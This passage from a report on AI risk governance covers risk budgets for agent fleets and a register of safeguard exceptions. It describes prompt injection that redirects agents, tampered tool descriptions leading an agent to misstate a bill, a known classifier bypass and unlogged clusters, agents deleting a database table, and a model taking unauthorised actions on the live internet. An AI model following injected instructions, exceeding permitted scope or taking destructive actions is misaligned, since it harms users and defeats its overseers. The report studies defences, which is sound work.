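This reasoning is strongest for misuse, because an attacker needs only one willing model. It is much weaker for accidents inside a company. If two developers each run agents that might sabotage their own research, the second adds its risk to the first, and neither makes the other's safeguards pointless. Even for misuse, the risks overlap only while the rival's safeguards are weak. If the careless developer repairs its safeguards and the others remain at 9, their models become the easiest to misuse. OpenAI's four conditions do not include restoring the old safeguards once a rival has repaired its own.

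Anthropic has placed some checks on its use of such comparisons. When they play a major part in a decision to proceed, the board and the Trust must approve the Risk Report. Anthropic also promises to disclose when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from rivals' models. Some of its commitments use comparisons to require more caution. It will delay its most capable models until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match or exceed their safeguards, and delay if necessary. Neither commitment applies if even one competitor at the frontier is careless or secretive, although Anthropic says it might pause anyway.

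The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, allows a narrower use of comparison. A developer that has signed the Code can skip some outside testing if its new model is at least as safe as a reference model for a given risk. The reference model must have gone through the full assessment or have been on the market before the Code was published, and the developer must know enough about its design and safeguards to make the comparison. In practice, the reference is usually one of the developer's own models. The developer must also have no reason to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable, which would make a rival's poorly guarded system difficult to use.

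## Risk budgets for AI agents: designs and tests

AI developers set no fixed overall limit on the exceptions they grant, but researchers have begun to design such limits for the actions of AI agents. Most of these actions are already permitted, so they are not strictly exceptions, but their risks can add up in the same way.

*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) gives the example of a company that runs 50 purchasing agents. Each agent handles one product line and may place orders of up to $50,000, with a limit on how often it orders. The company is willing to put $250,000 at risk over a trading day. On most days the agents buy at different times and stay within that figure. Then a supplier's prices jump, every agent receives the same alert, and it is sensible for each to buy immediately. Every order complies with its agent's limits, but together the orders put more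 than $250,000 at risk.

### How the account works

The charge for an action is based on the loss that may remain after the company has tried every remedy, such as cancelling the order or claiming a refund. Nobody knows that loss in advance, so Mohammadi and Bindschaedler charge its 95th percentile, which the loss should exceed only one time in 20. Financial firms call this figure value-at-risk. In the study's simulation, the company loses 25 per cent of a purchase's value on average, and the 95th percentile of the loss is 52 per cent. A $15,000 order therefore has an average loss of $3,750 and a charge of $7,800, so a $250,000 budget covers 32 such orders.

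Each action counts against three accounts: the agent's, the workflow's, and the owner's, here the company's. Before the agent acts, the software checks all three and reserves the charge in each, all in a single step. Otherwise, two agents could both see the last $10,000 in an account and both use it. If any account has too little left, the software refuses the action. It confirms the reservation if the action goes ahead, and cancels it if the agent abandons the action or a remedy succeeds.

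Agents do not set their own charges, because an agent under an attacker's control might describe an irreversible transfer as refundable. A registry identifies each action from evidence outside the agent's control, such as the tool the agent calls and the receipt that arrives later. If the registry cannot identify an action, the software applies the highest charge that might fit.

When a person approves an action that the remaining budget cannot cover, the budget stays the same. The action is charged to a separate, audited allocation, which records the extra risk. In one test, an authority could approve up to 50 extra actions per window. Activity after a price alert recovered to 93 per cent, with $75,000 in approved exposure. However, the study does not count approved exposure as overshooting, so a lenient authority could let the company lose more than $250,000 without any run counting as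 a failure.

### The simulated purchasing fleet

The simulation divides time into 1,000 steps. Normally each agent has one chance in 2,000 of proposing a purchase at each step, but for 50 steps after the price alert it has one chance in 20. That works out at about 125 proposals during those 50 steps and 24 during the rest of the simulation. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler ran the simulation 300 times with only individual limits and 300 times with the shared budget as well.

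The fleet's losses exceeded the $250,000 tolerance in every run when only individual limits applied, averaging 2.4 times that amount. They never exceeded it with the budget in place, so the true overshoot rate is below about 1.3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. When the budget was fully used, losses came to about 48 per cent of the tolerance, because each purchase is charged at 52 per cent of its value but the average loss is 25 per cent. This leaves roughly half of the tolerance as a safety margin.

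Individual limits were safe with 10 agents, but losses reached 9.7 times the tolerance with 200 agents and 48 times with 1,000. Much of this increase comes from keeping the tolerance at $250,000 as agents are added, since 20 times as many agents produce about 20 times the loss. A company with 1,000 agents would probably tolerate larger losses or give each agent a lower limit. But lower individual limits are a poor substitute for a shared account. Splitting $250,000 equally among 50 agents would give each $5,000, less than the charge for one $15,000 order, so the software would refuse ordinary purchases even on days when the company had plenty of its risk budget left.

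The shared account also limited theft. Attackers who controlled several agents tried to move $1.5 million in orders small enough to pass the individual limits. Those limits alone stopped none of it, while the budget kept the loss to $459,000, however finely the attackers split the orders. Capping each agent's share at 5 per cent of the budget reduced the loss to $200,000.

A simpler alternative is to halt the fleet once its observed losses reach $250,000. This worked almost perfectly when the software registered losses immediately, but with a delay of 50 steps, losses reached 2.2 times the tolerance. Like Google's error budgets, this method counts failures only after they happen, which is too late for irreversible purchases.

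The budget presumably blocked some good purchases. It let through all the routine purchases before the burst, but only 14 per cent of those during the burst and few afterwards, until the next window. A single faulty workflow could also exhaust the company's account, which left the other workflows with 48 per cent of their normal activity. Capping each workflow at 60 per cent of the budget raised that to 89 per cent.

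Another weakness was that the account started afresh in each window, which let attackers get 72 per cent of a campaign through by spreading it over three windows. A single account of one and a half times the tolerance for the whole period did not fix this, because it either stopped ordinary work or made no difference.

### When the charges are wrong

The budget's perfect record depends on correct charges. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler also tested what happens without them.

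| Condition | Runs that exceeded the tolerance |
|---|---|
| Correct charges | 0% |
| Every charge half the correct amount | 32% |
| Budget twice the tolerance | 33% |
| Final transfers labelled as refundable | 77% |
| Alert cuts average recovery from 75% to 25% | 59% |
| The same, with new charges after 5 steps | 39% |

Halving the charges removes nearly all of the safety margin. A purchase then has a charge of 26 per cent of its value and an average loss of 25 per cent, so a full account produces losses of about 96 per cent of the tolerance, and chance variation pushes about a third of runs over it. Doubling the budget has the same effect. Charges that are too high do less damage and are easier to notice. At four times the correct level, the fleet carried out only 5 per cent, by value, of the purchases it proposed. Designers who are unsure should therefore choose the higher charge.

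In the mislabelling test, colluding agents moved $1.0 million by labelling final transfers as refundable. The registry is meant to prevent this, so the 77 per cent measures how much the design relies on the registry.

The shared alert is harder to guard against because each charge was correct on an ordinary day. When many agents buy the same goods at once, they may all recover less. In the test, the average loss rose from 25 to 75 per cent of the purchase value while the charge stayed at 52 per cent, so the account appeared to have room that no longer existed. This is a common cause, like the bad fuel that disables both of a plant's generators. New charges helped only if they came almost immediately, and did no good after a delay of ten steps. The fleet proposes about 2.5 purchases a step during a burst, or about 25 during that delay, and an empty account has room for only 32 of median size.

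Counting each action against the risk budget according to its type is still worthwhile when actions are labeled honestly. With a mix of refundable and final purchases, this method let the fleet do 1.8 times as much business as a cap on face value did, at the same level of safety.

### Whether agents act together

The simulation assumes that a shared event makes many agents do the same thing. To test this, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler examined 38,452 records of agents working on two public benchmarks. On τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, the action an agent took depended far more on the task than on the agent. On AgentDojo, agents with different tasks met the same hostile instruction in a shared document or message. On average, 84 per cent of them took the same external action, and the share was never below 48 per cent.

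The τ-bench result is weak evidence of correlated actions, because agents that do the same task correctly ought to take the same action. AgentDojo provides stronger evidence, since its agents had different jobs. Neither benchmark records how much money could be recovered, so the data support the claim that actions are correlated but not the fall in recovery on which the 59 per cent figure depends.

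Other experiments measure how far agents make the same mistakes. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten agents on the same model were worth only about 1.4 independent forecasters. The effective number of forecasters among *n* agents whose errors have an average correlation of ρ is:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

The measured correlation was about 0.68, which keeps the effective number of independent agents below 1.5 however many the owner adds. Agreement among such agents is poor evidence that they are right. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that a single hostile prompt can make them fail together while their consensus looks reliable.

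Using several models may not solve the problem. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and set aside the part of each response that pushed the price towards the asset's true value. The remaining parts were correlated across models, more strongly for more capable ones. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. Even averaging over a very large number of such models would leave about half the variance of a single one.

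Correlation can help or harm. In a simulated market, Ross and colleagues found that prices followed true values more closely as AI traders replaced random ones. But when they used commentary to tell every trader that the stated value was 25 to 30 per cent too high, pricing errors rose to between five and seven times the baseline.

Agents can also copy one another. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) had large populations of agents recommend unfamiliar songs. When the agents could see earlier recommendations, some songs took a large lead regardless of their appeal. The agents generally herded far more than people do and were worse at correcting themselves. Purchasing agents that can see one another's orders might respond to a small price movement with a burst of orders, even without an outside alert.

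### Why value-at-risk can mislead

Adding values-at-risk can understate the combined risk even when every charge is correct. *Expected Shortfall as a Tool for Financial Risk Management* (Acerbi, Nordio and Sirtori, 2001) gives an example with two bonds. Each normally pays 100, but has a 3 per cent chance of paying 70 and a 2 per cent chance of paying 90. The two never default together. Each bond is worth 98.9 on average, and a loss is the shortfall from that average.

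| Measure, for the worst 5% of cases | One bond | Sum for two | Both bonds together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value-at-risk | 8.9 | 17.8 | 27.8 |
| Expected shortfall | 20.9 | 41.8 | 27.8 |

Value-at-risk is the mildest loss among the worst 5 per cent of cases. For one bond, this is the loss when it pays 90, and the worse outcome of 70 does not affect the figure. When both bonds are held, the chance that at least one pays 70 is 6 per cent, so the worst 5 per cent of cases all include that loss. A budget that counted 8.9 for each bond would total 17.8, but the true value-at-risk is 27.8.

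Expected shortfall is the average loss across the worst 5 per cent of cases. Acerbi and colleagues prove that the expected shortfall of two positions together never exceeds the sum of their separate ones, whether or not the losses are correlated. This is because each position's average loss in the pair's worst 5 per cent of cases cannot exceed its average loss in its own worst 5 per cent. A budget that adds expected shortfalls may therefore overstate the combined expected shortfall but never understates it.

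*On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* shows that defining expected shortfall as the simple average of losses beyond the value-at-risk can break the rule when the loss distribution has jumps.

The difference between value-at-risk and expected shortfall matters most for rare disasters. Suppose an action has a 4 per cent chance of losing $1 million and otherwise does no harm. Its value-at-risk at the 95th percentile is zero, so an agent with a budget based on that measure could repeat it without limit. After 20 independent attempts, the chance of at least one disaster is 56 per cent. The action's expected shortfall is $800,000, because the disaster makes up four fifths of the worst 5 per cent of cases. A $250,000 budget based on expected shortfall would therefore rule out even the first attempt.

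Mohammadi and Bindschaedler acknowledge the problem. They chose value-at-risk because operators know it and simulating it takes little computation, but their accounts would also work with expected shortfall. That change alone would not fix the failure after the shared alert, because the proof covers losses measured under the right probabilities, and the alert changes those probabilities. In their simulation, the expected shortfall is about 60 per cent of a purchase's value, while the average loss after the alert is 75 per cent.

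The proof also assumes that the combined loss is the sum of the separate losses. If one agent deletes a database and another deletes its backup, each action alone may cause little loss, but together they destroy the data, as with the interacting barriers described earlier.

### Reserves that cover a whole run

*Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) describes a design that aims to cover an agent's losses over a whole run. It compares each action with a fixed safe default, such as logging a proposed deletion instead of deleting a database table, or drafting a large refund for a person to approve instead of paying it. The design sets a charge, called a reserve, to cover the extra loss the action might cause compared with the default. Reading data, adding records and making small payments carry no charge.

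The software first quotes a reserve for the action. It then sets that amount aside from the budget and issues a permit. It commits the action only if the relevant data have not changed since the quote. If the budget can't cover the reserve, the software substitutes the safe default or asks a person. The whole reserve counts against the budget even when the action does no harm, so the budget runs out sooner than it would if only actual losses counted.

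In return, Chen can guarantee a limit, α, on the chance that total losses ever exceed total reserves during the run. Each action gets a share of α, and its reserve must be large enough that, given everything that has happened so far, the chance of the loss exceeding it is no more than that share. By the union bound, the total reserves then cover the total losses throughout the run with a probability of at least 1 − α. The bound applies here because each reserve is set in light of the earlier actions, unlike the charges for the three barriers. The reserves are hard to estimate. If α is 5 per cent and is split equally among 100 actions, each reserve may fall short only one time in 2,000, and few organisations have enough data to estimate the size of such a rare loss.

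A companion paper, *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), adds that the risk measure must be time-consistent, so calculating expected shortfall separately before each action is not enough. Time consistency roughly means that if one plan will look safer than another tomorrow whatever happens, it must also look safer today.

Chen tested the design on a database, a simulated refund desk and τ-bench's retail and airline records. The budget needed to release half of the agents' authority ranged from 289 units at the refund desk to 6,457 for the database, a factor of 22, so a budget chosen for one kind of work can be useless for another.

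A budget large enough for the worst action will permit that action unless someone also judges whether it is a good idea. In the database test, Chen replayed 360 recorded runs in which the agents could delete a table. With a budget of 6,250 units, no agent deleted it, and the average loss was $227. With 6,500 units, 4 per cent more, agents deleted it in 53 per cent of runs, and the average loss rose to $947. The deletion required a reserve of about 6,400 units, so the larger budget covered one deletion.

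In live tests, three models each worked on two database tasks, with five runs per task. A budget of 500 units prevented every loss that had occurred without the system, as expected, because the reserves for the harmful actions were far above 500. With a budget of 6,500 units, two of the models deleted the table in all five runs, while the third deleted it in only two. Losses under the same budget can therefore depend on the model.

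The first version of the rules had a gap like the one in the nuclear thresholds. A $500 refund needed a reserve of 675 and exceeded the budget, but ten $50 coupons needed no reserve because each counted as a small payment. Chen fixed this by adding up payments to the same customer over a rolling window and checking the whole set before paying any of it. The coupons then needed the same reserve of 675 as the refund. The fix works only if the software links the payments to each other.

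### Budgets that count activity

Some designs don't estimate losses. RATION, built by researchers at the AI company Perplexity and two American universities, limits how much an agent does during a task (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, *RATION*, 2026). It is meant mainly to defend against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. Such an instruction might make an agent restart a service repeatedly, which would keep the service offline even though each restart is permitted.

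RATION takes some limits from the user's request, such as "at most three emails", and blocks any action that would break them. It also sets thresholds for three quantities: tool calls, calls that change data or contact outsiders, and tokens (the units of text a model processes). Each threshold is the 95th percentile from harmless past runs of similar tasks. When an agent is about to pass a threshold, RATION holds the call and prompts the agent to reconsider. It then raises the threshold by half, and the agent may propose the same call again.

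These thresholds are more like alarms than allowances because they rise after each intervention. A threshold of 20 calls becomes 30 after the first intervention and 45 after the second, and would reach about 1,150 after the tenth. The limits from the user's request stay fixed, so they are true allowances.

Du and colleagues tested RATION with real models on four security benchmarks. On the hardest, DTap, it reduced the share of successful attacks from 38.7 to 16.5 per cent. On the other three, the share was between 47 and 63 per cent without RATION and at most 1.4 per cent with it. Agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. The researchers also added the controls one at a time, which showed how much the running totals contributed.

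| Controls in force | Successful attacks, AgentDyn | Successful attacks, DTap (telecoms) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.7% | 42.3% |
| The user's limits on single actions | 22.4% | 17.2% |
| Plus the user's limits on totals | 9.1% | 14.7% |
| Plus a list of permitted tools | 5.9% | 6.4% |
| Plus thresholds from past runs | 1.4% | 6.4% |

The user's own totals prevented many attacks on AgentDyn and a few on DTap. The thresholds from past runs stopped further attacks on AgentDyn, but the share of tasks that agents completed under attack also fell from 63.6 to 57.3 per cent. On DTap, the thresholds stopped no further attacks. Checks on single actions accounted for most of the prevented attacks in both cases, which is a good reason to combine them with totals.

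Attackers who knew how RATION worked raised their success rate on the telecoms tasks from 6.4 per cent to as much as 15.7 per cent. They altered the descriptions of the agent's tools, which the design assumes nobody can tamper with. In one case an agent looked up a bill of $75.89 and told the customer it was $80. Every tool call was normal, so counting the calls could not have revealed the error. Restoring the original descriptions reduced the rate to 1.2 per cent.

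RATION's totals also cover one task at a time. Fifty purchasing agents that each placed a normal number of orders would stay below every threshold, so the design does not address the problem the irreversibility budget was built to solve.

In *The Controllability Trap*, Sahoo (2026) proposes a budget for groups of military agents. Each action has a score from 0 (fully reversible) to 1 (irreversible, such as sending an authorisation to release a weapon). The software adds up each agent's scores, and when the total reaches a limit set by the commander, the agent must pause until a person authorises it to continue. The group also has a limit. In Sahoo's example, eight surveillance drones have 5 points each, or 40 in total, but the group may use only 25.

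The scale is too coarse for the worst actions because no score exceeds 1. A drone with 5 points could in principle send five weapon authorisations before this rule made it pause, though other rules would presumably apply. Adding up the scores also ignores how actions interact. The pause helps only if the commander examines the request, but users of coding agents approve more than 90 per cent of prompts. Sahoo illustrates the scheme with an invented mission but ran no experiment on it, and notes that the measures still need calibration.

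| Design | What it counts | Who shares the account | What happens at the limit | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mohammadi and Bindschaedler | 95th percentile of the loss after recovery | Agent, workflow and owner | Refusal, or separate approval | Simulation, 300 runs per setting |
| Chen | Possible loss beyond a safe default | Actions within one defined case | Safe default, or a person decides | Replayed records and 150 live runs |
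| Du and colleagues | Calls, data changes and tokens; the user's limits | One task | User's limits block; thresholds rise by half | Four security benchmarks |
| Sahoo | Irreversibility score from 0 to 1 | Agent and group | Pause for a person | Invented scenario |

### What simulated prices can show

In the purchasing simulation, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler drew the losses from the same probability distribution they used to set the charges, so the charges were certain to be correct. The charges were also generous, so a program that kept their total within the limit could be expected to keep losses within it too. The result shows that the design is coherent and that individual limits cannot do the same job, but not that anyone can find the right charges for a real fleet.

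The failure rates depend on invented figures, such as a burst in which agents buy 100 times as often as usual, so they are not forecasts either. If the alert had cut average recovery from 75 per cent to 60 per cent instead of to 25 per cent, the average loss would have been 40 per cent of a purchase's value. That is still below the charge of 52 per cent, and the budget would probably have held in most runs. The simulation is more useful for finding which errors matter and in which direction they are dangerous.

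A real company would have to estimate its charges from records. Among 100 past purchases, only about five have losses above the 95th percentile, and perhaps none of those five happened during a price spike. Losses on purchases are also easier to estimate than harm from leaked data or a damaged reputation, because only purchases have receipts that eventually show how much money came back.

The software also needs to be tested across several machines and through crashes. Reserving and confirming a charge took 2.6 millionths of a second, but the test ran on one machine that kept its accounts in memory and would have lost them in a crash. A fleet needs accounts that survive failures and that no two machines can draw on at once, which takes longer. The simulation also never returned unused charges to the account, so it probably overstates the lost work.

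A company could learn more by running such a budget alongside a working fleet of agents without letting it block actions. The log would show which actions the budget would have blocked, and the receipts would show whether the charges had covered the losses. The company would still have to wait for a real shared shock to find out whether the charges cover losses when many agents act at once.

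## A register of exceptions for an AI developer and the problem of pricing them

A purchasing agent's losses eventually show up in receipts, but no comparable record shows how much danger a developer adds when it lets a customer use a model without its usual safeguards. Someone therefore has to judge how much of the risk budget each exception uses. The register below is for an invented AI developer with five exceptions in force in mid-January.

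| Entry | Exception | Safeguard affected | Reason | Owner | Expires | Other entries on the same safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 security firms may use the model without the classifier that blocks help with cyberattacks | Classifier | The firms test their clients' defences | Head of customer access | 30 June | D |
| B | Testers spend one week instead of four on a new model's security evaluation | Evaluation | A launch date | Head of evaluations | 15 February | None |
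| C | One computing cluster saves no transcripts | Logging | Engineers are replacing its storage | Head of infrastructure | 31 March | None |
| D | A known trick for getting past the classifier still works | Classifier | The repair blocks too many harmless requests | Head of safeguards | 28 February | A |
| E | The staff's coding agents may use the internet without asking | Approval of agents' actions | Approvals slow down research | Head of research | 30 June | None |

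Two further fields are the same for every entry. The baseline is the model with all its standard safeguards working. The charge is the added probability of a catastrophe before the exception expires, which the reviewers put between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. Charges can be added only if they refer to the same outcome, so a catastrophe here always means an event that kills more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, cite those thresholds from California's SB 53.

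### Five approvals that depend on one another

Each request had a decent argument behind it when a reviewer read it alone.

| Entry | Why it passed | Entries that weaken the argument |
|---|---|---|
| A (exempt firms) | Staff read the transcripts and would notice misuse | C |
| B (short evaluation) | The classifier would block dangers that the testers missed | A, D |
| C (no transcripts) | The classifier blocks dangerous requests as they arrive | A, D |
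| D (delayed repair) | Transcripts show who is using the trick | C |
| E (agents online) | The evaluation would reveal a reckless model, and transcripts record what agents do | B, C |

The logging gap weakens the case for three of the other four entries. The register doesn't show this, because its last column lists only exceptions to the same safeguard. It needs another field for the safeguards that each approval relies on. Reviewers could then use the register to find every approval that relies on transcripts when they consider a request to suspend logging, and they should also check for gaps in the transcripts when a new request relies on them.

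If a thief takes over an account at one of the 40 firms and happens to reach the cluster that keeps no transcripts, no classifier blocks the thief's requests and nobody can read them afterwards. A joint review could easily prevent this by keeping the exempt firms off that cluster until the new storage works. It could also keep the agents off the cluster and delay their internet access until the testers have finished the other three weeks of evaluation. Most of the exceptions would remain in place with conditions attached, and reviewers could work out those conditions without estimating a probability.

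### A limit that falls inside the range

Suppose the developer also has an allowance of 1 in 1,000. Even if the five risks were separate, which they are not, their total would lie between 5 in 100,000 and 5 in 1,000. That is anywhere from a twentieth of the allowance to five times it, so the developer cannot use the allowance to decide whether the exceptions are acceptable. The same allowance would permit 100 exceptions at the lowest risk estimate but only one at the highest.

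If the analyst replaces each range with a single figure, the answer depends on how they pick that figure.

- The middle of the range in multiples is 1 in 10,000, since that is ten times the lowest charge and a tenth of the highest. The total is then half the allowance.
- The halfway point in ordinary arithmetic is about 5 in 10,000, and the total is about two and a half times the allowance.
- If the analyst spreads belief evenly over the multiples, so that each factor of ten is equally likely, the average charge is about 2.15 in 10,000. The total comes to 1.07 in 1,000, just over the allowance.

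The last of the three methods is the most defensible, because averages can be added even when the errors behind them are related. But the even spread is a guess, and a manager who wanted a particular answer could choose the method that gave it.

The errors also may not cancel as the register grows. Independent errors would tend to cancel, but five risk estimates by the same team about the same model could easily all err in the same direction.

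### How far apart the estimates are

The hundredfold range is invented, but published work on AI risk gives some idea of whether it is reasonable. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of attacks, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model estimates the yearly damage by multiplying four factors:

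yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The researchers first estimated these factors for attackers who make little or no use of AI. They then asked how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve a given task from a security benchmark. For ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms, nine security experts answered twice, with a discussion in between. The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), describes how experts write down their reasons and see where the group disagrees before they revise their figures. A simulation then drew repeatedly from the experts' ranges, taking all the factors in each draw from the same expert, to produce a distribution for the total.

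Murray and colleagues also had language models answer in the experts' place. The two sets of probabilities differed by under 6 per cent on average, but the language models' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 per cent lower. The resulting increases in total risk differed by more than a factor of ten in some cases. Moderate disagreements grow quickly in a model of this kind because it multiplies the factors together. If one analyst's estimate is twice another's for each of the four factors, their results differ by a factor of 16.

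The human experts also disagreed with each other, and their estimates of quantities diverged more as the benchmark tasks got harder. One expert's figure for attacks with AI was a third of the figure without it, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They published the numbers so that critics could point to the particular estimate they reject, which is hard to do with a word like "moderate".

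The register's charges are supposed to measure the probability of catastrophic outcomes, the subject on which experts agree least. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts in repeated rounds. Their median scores for expected harm clustered around "substantial", but they differed sharply over how much probability to give to catastrophic outcomes.

Jackson and colleagues held a workshop with 22 experts and found no consensus on which method is best, although the EU's Code of Practice tells developers to use "state of the art" methods. Most current models assume that their parameters are independent, mainly because estimating how each pair is related takes a lot of work. Five parameters form ten pairs, and ten parameters form 45. The assumption is rarely justified, since an AI system good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. More detail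 may not help, because an elaborate model built on poor data can look more accurate than it is.

The results are even harder to check, because the catastrophes in these models have not happened, whereas an insurer can compare a flood model with records of past floods. Analysts can test how much the results change when they alter an assumption, and whether different models produce the same ranking of dangers. If the rankings agree, a developer can use them to decide which exception to close first, even when the totals differ.

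Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, explain why the nuclear method does not transfer directly. An analyst can divide a power grid into generators, lines and breakers and combine their failure rates, but a neural network does not divide into parts of that kind and may fail in ways that nobody has listed. They ask assessors to trace how a system's abilities could lead to harm in society, to place likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as factors of ten, and to record the assumptions behind each estimate.

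Bands that wide can still settle some cases. If all five charges fell between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000, the total could not exceed 5 in 10,000, and separate exceptions would fit within the allowance. If they fell in the next band up, the total could again be above or below the limit.

### Thresholds that do not measure risk

Developers could avoid some of this difficulty if their safety policies already set a tolerable level of risk to divide up. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that the policies mostly contain capability thresholds instead. When a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the developer adds certain safeguards. Many developers also judge marginal risk, the difference a model makes compared with a baseline, but they choose different baselines, so two developers' figures could not be combined in one budget.

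Some thresholds are numerical. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's criteria for releasing a system. The system must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. These criteria measure behaviour, so a model that answers 4 per cent of restricted questions meets the first criterion however many people ask them and however dangerous the answers are.

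Anthropic mostly describes risk in words rather than numbers. In its scaling policy, it recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely, and concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good assessment. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) rated the risk from misaligned models as "very low, but not fully negligible". That rating and those in the later Risk Reports can't be added up because they aren't numbers.

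A verbal rating can also be overconfident. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report rated the risk from automated research as very low. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support that rating.

### CENTRY's budgets for components

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a numerical budget. Their program would monitor an AI system as it runs and divide its risk among three components: datasets, hardware and models. It predicts how the system will interact with its surroundings, compares that prediction with what happens, and infers which component best explains any difference. It can then restrict the use of that component. Each component has to stay within its own limit. If each limit were 10, risks of 12, 4 and 4 would require action, even though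 their total of 20 is below the combined limit of 30.

Entries in the register would fit awkwardly into this scheme. Approving agents' actions is a form of human oversight, and the basic version of CENTRY excludes oversight, external tools and the setting in which people use the system. Banerjee and Raju say that others could add such components.

The program also has to infer the true risks from behaviour, and its guarantees depend on well-calibrated estimates and effective interventions. Suppose a successful intervention cuts the one component over its limit by at least 1 unit on average, while an unsuccessful one may let the three risks grow by up to 3 units in total. CENTRY's theorem then guarantees that total risk will not rise on average only if interventions succeed at least 75 per cent of the time. Banerjee and Raju make clear that users must establish that success rate themselves,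 so the main difficulty becomes estimating how reliable the interventions are rather than how large the risk is.

Interactions between components are also a problem. CENTRY treats the total as roughly the sum of the three components and assigns any interaction to one of them. The exact method for calculating each component's share assumes that the total doubles when every component's rating doubles. That assumption fails for successive barriers, because doubling the failure rates of two independent barriers quadruples the chance that both fail.

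### Why severity scores cannot simply be added

An organisation without probability estimates might score each exception from 1 to 5 and cap the total. If the scores only rank exceptions, their sum is meaningless, because the step from 1 to 2 may not be the same size as the step from 4 to 5. Five trivial exceptions scored 1 would use as much of the cap as one serious exception scored 5.

Scores based on factors of ten have a definite meaning, but adding them across exceptions gives the wrong total. For example, an exception with a 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance of causing $1 billion (10⁹) of damage has a likelihood score of −4 and a severity score of 9. Adding these two scores is correct, because adding exponents multiplies the numbers. The result is 5, which stands for an expected loss of 10⁵ dollars, or $100,000.

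A second, identical but separate exception brings the total expected loss to $200,000, which corresponds to a score of about 5.3. Adding the two scores would give 10, which stands for $10 billion. The office therefore has to convert each score back into an amount, add the amounts and convert the total to a score. Ten separate exceptions at level 5 then have the same total expected loss as one at level 6.

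### Rules that need no probabilities

Several simpler rules would catch at least some of the problems in the register. If the developer allowed only one open exception per safeguard, it would have to block the trick in entry D or suspend the exemption in entry A. This rule would not address the logging gap. Its effect would also depend on how finely the developer divides its safeguards, since two classifiers listed separately could each have an exception.

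A list of forbidden combinations suits the logging gap better. The developer could forbid using a model when both the classifier and the transcripts are missing. Anthropic adopted something close to this in August 2026 for tests of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Outside testers who run unreleased models with reduced safeguards must by default keep them off the internet, and should verify this before every evaluation. Anthropic can still allow internet access for tests that need it, but then it works with the testers on whether they can reliably detect and halt a model that leaves its permitted scope.

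An incident at the UK AI Security Institute shows what such a rule might catch. The institute was deliberately running Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and without its cyber safeguards when the model took unauthorised actions on the live internet. A rule against combining the two would at least have forced somebody to justify doing so. Reviewers can also check combinations by hand while the register is short, since five entries form only ten pairs. However, they can forbid only the combinations they have thought of.

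Mandatory expiry dates are easy to enforce and help with exceptions people forget, such as the flag on Anthropic's contractor platforms. They limit how long a dangerous pair of exceptions stays open, but a day may be enough for an attacker. They also achieve little if owners can renew an entry by clicking a button.

The developer could instead count every exception at the top of its risk range. At 1 in 1,000 each, only one would fit within the allowance. An owner could get a lower figure by producing evidence, which would give people who want exceptions a reason to pay for tests. Anthropic applied similar caution to a verbal rating. The Next Web reports that the company raised its misalignment rating in August because of uncertainty, while stating that its arguments probably still supported "very low". If the figures are high, however, staff who expect a refusal may stop asking and make exceptions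 without registering them, which would be worse than having them in the register.

Periodic joint review takes the most work of these rules and is probably the most useful, because it can find combinations that nobody listed in advance. Anthropic did something similar in April 2026 with its training environments, the tasks on which its models practise. It froze changes to them for about a month, flagged over 10 per cent of them for faults, and required each repaired environment to be recertified before use. These defects had accumulated much as exceptions do, as staff produced environments faster than the company could vet them. The review was also imperfect, because human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some automatic warnings as false alarms.

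A sensible minimum for the register above would be expiry dates, a short list of forbidden combinations and a joint review about once a month. A cap per safeguard adds some protection with little extra burden. High charges make the most sense for exceptions whose worst outcome would be irreparable.

### New charges for a new model

The risk charged to an exception is estimated for a particular model. When the developer replaces that model with a more capable one, the exemption for the 40 firms may permit far more, even if its wording stays the same.

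Exempting a customer can suddenly use much more of the risk budget once a model gets past the one step that used to defeat attackers. In Murray and colleagues' model of attacks on large infrastructure, the simulated experts thought that the AI systems of 2025 could give little help with sophisticated break-ins, but they expected a system that solved every task in the benchmark to help with real break-ins.

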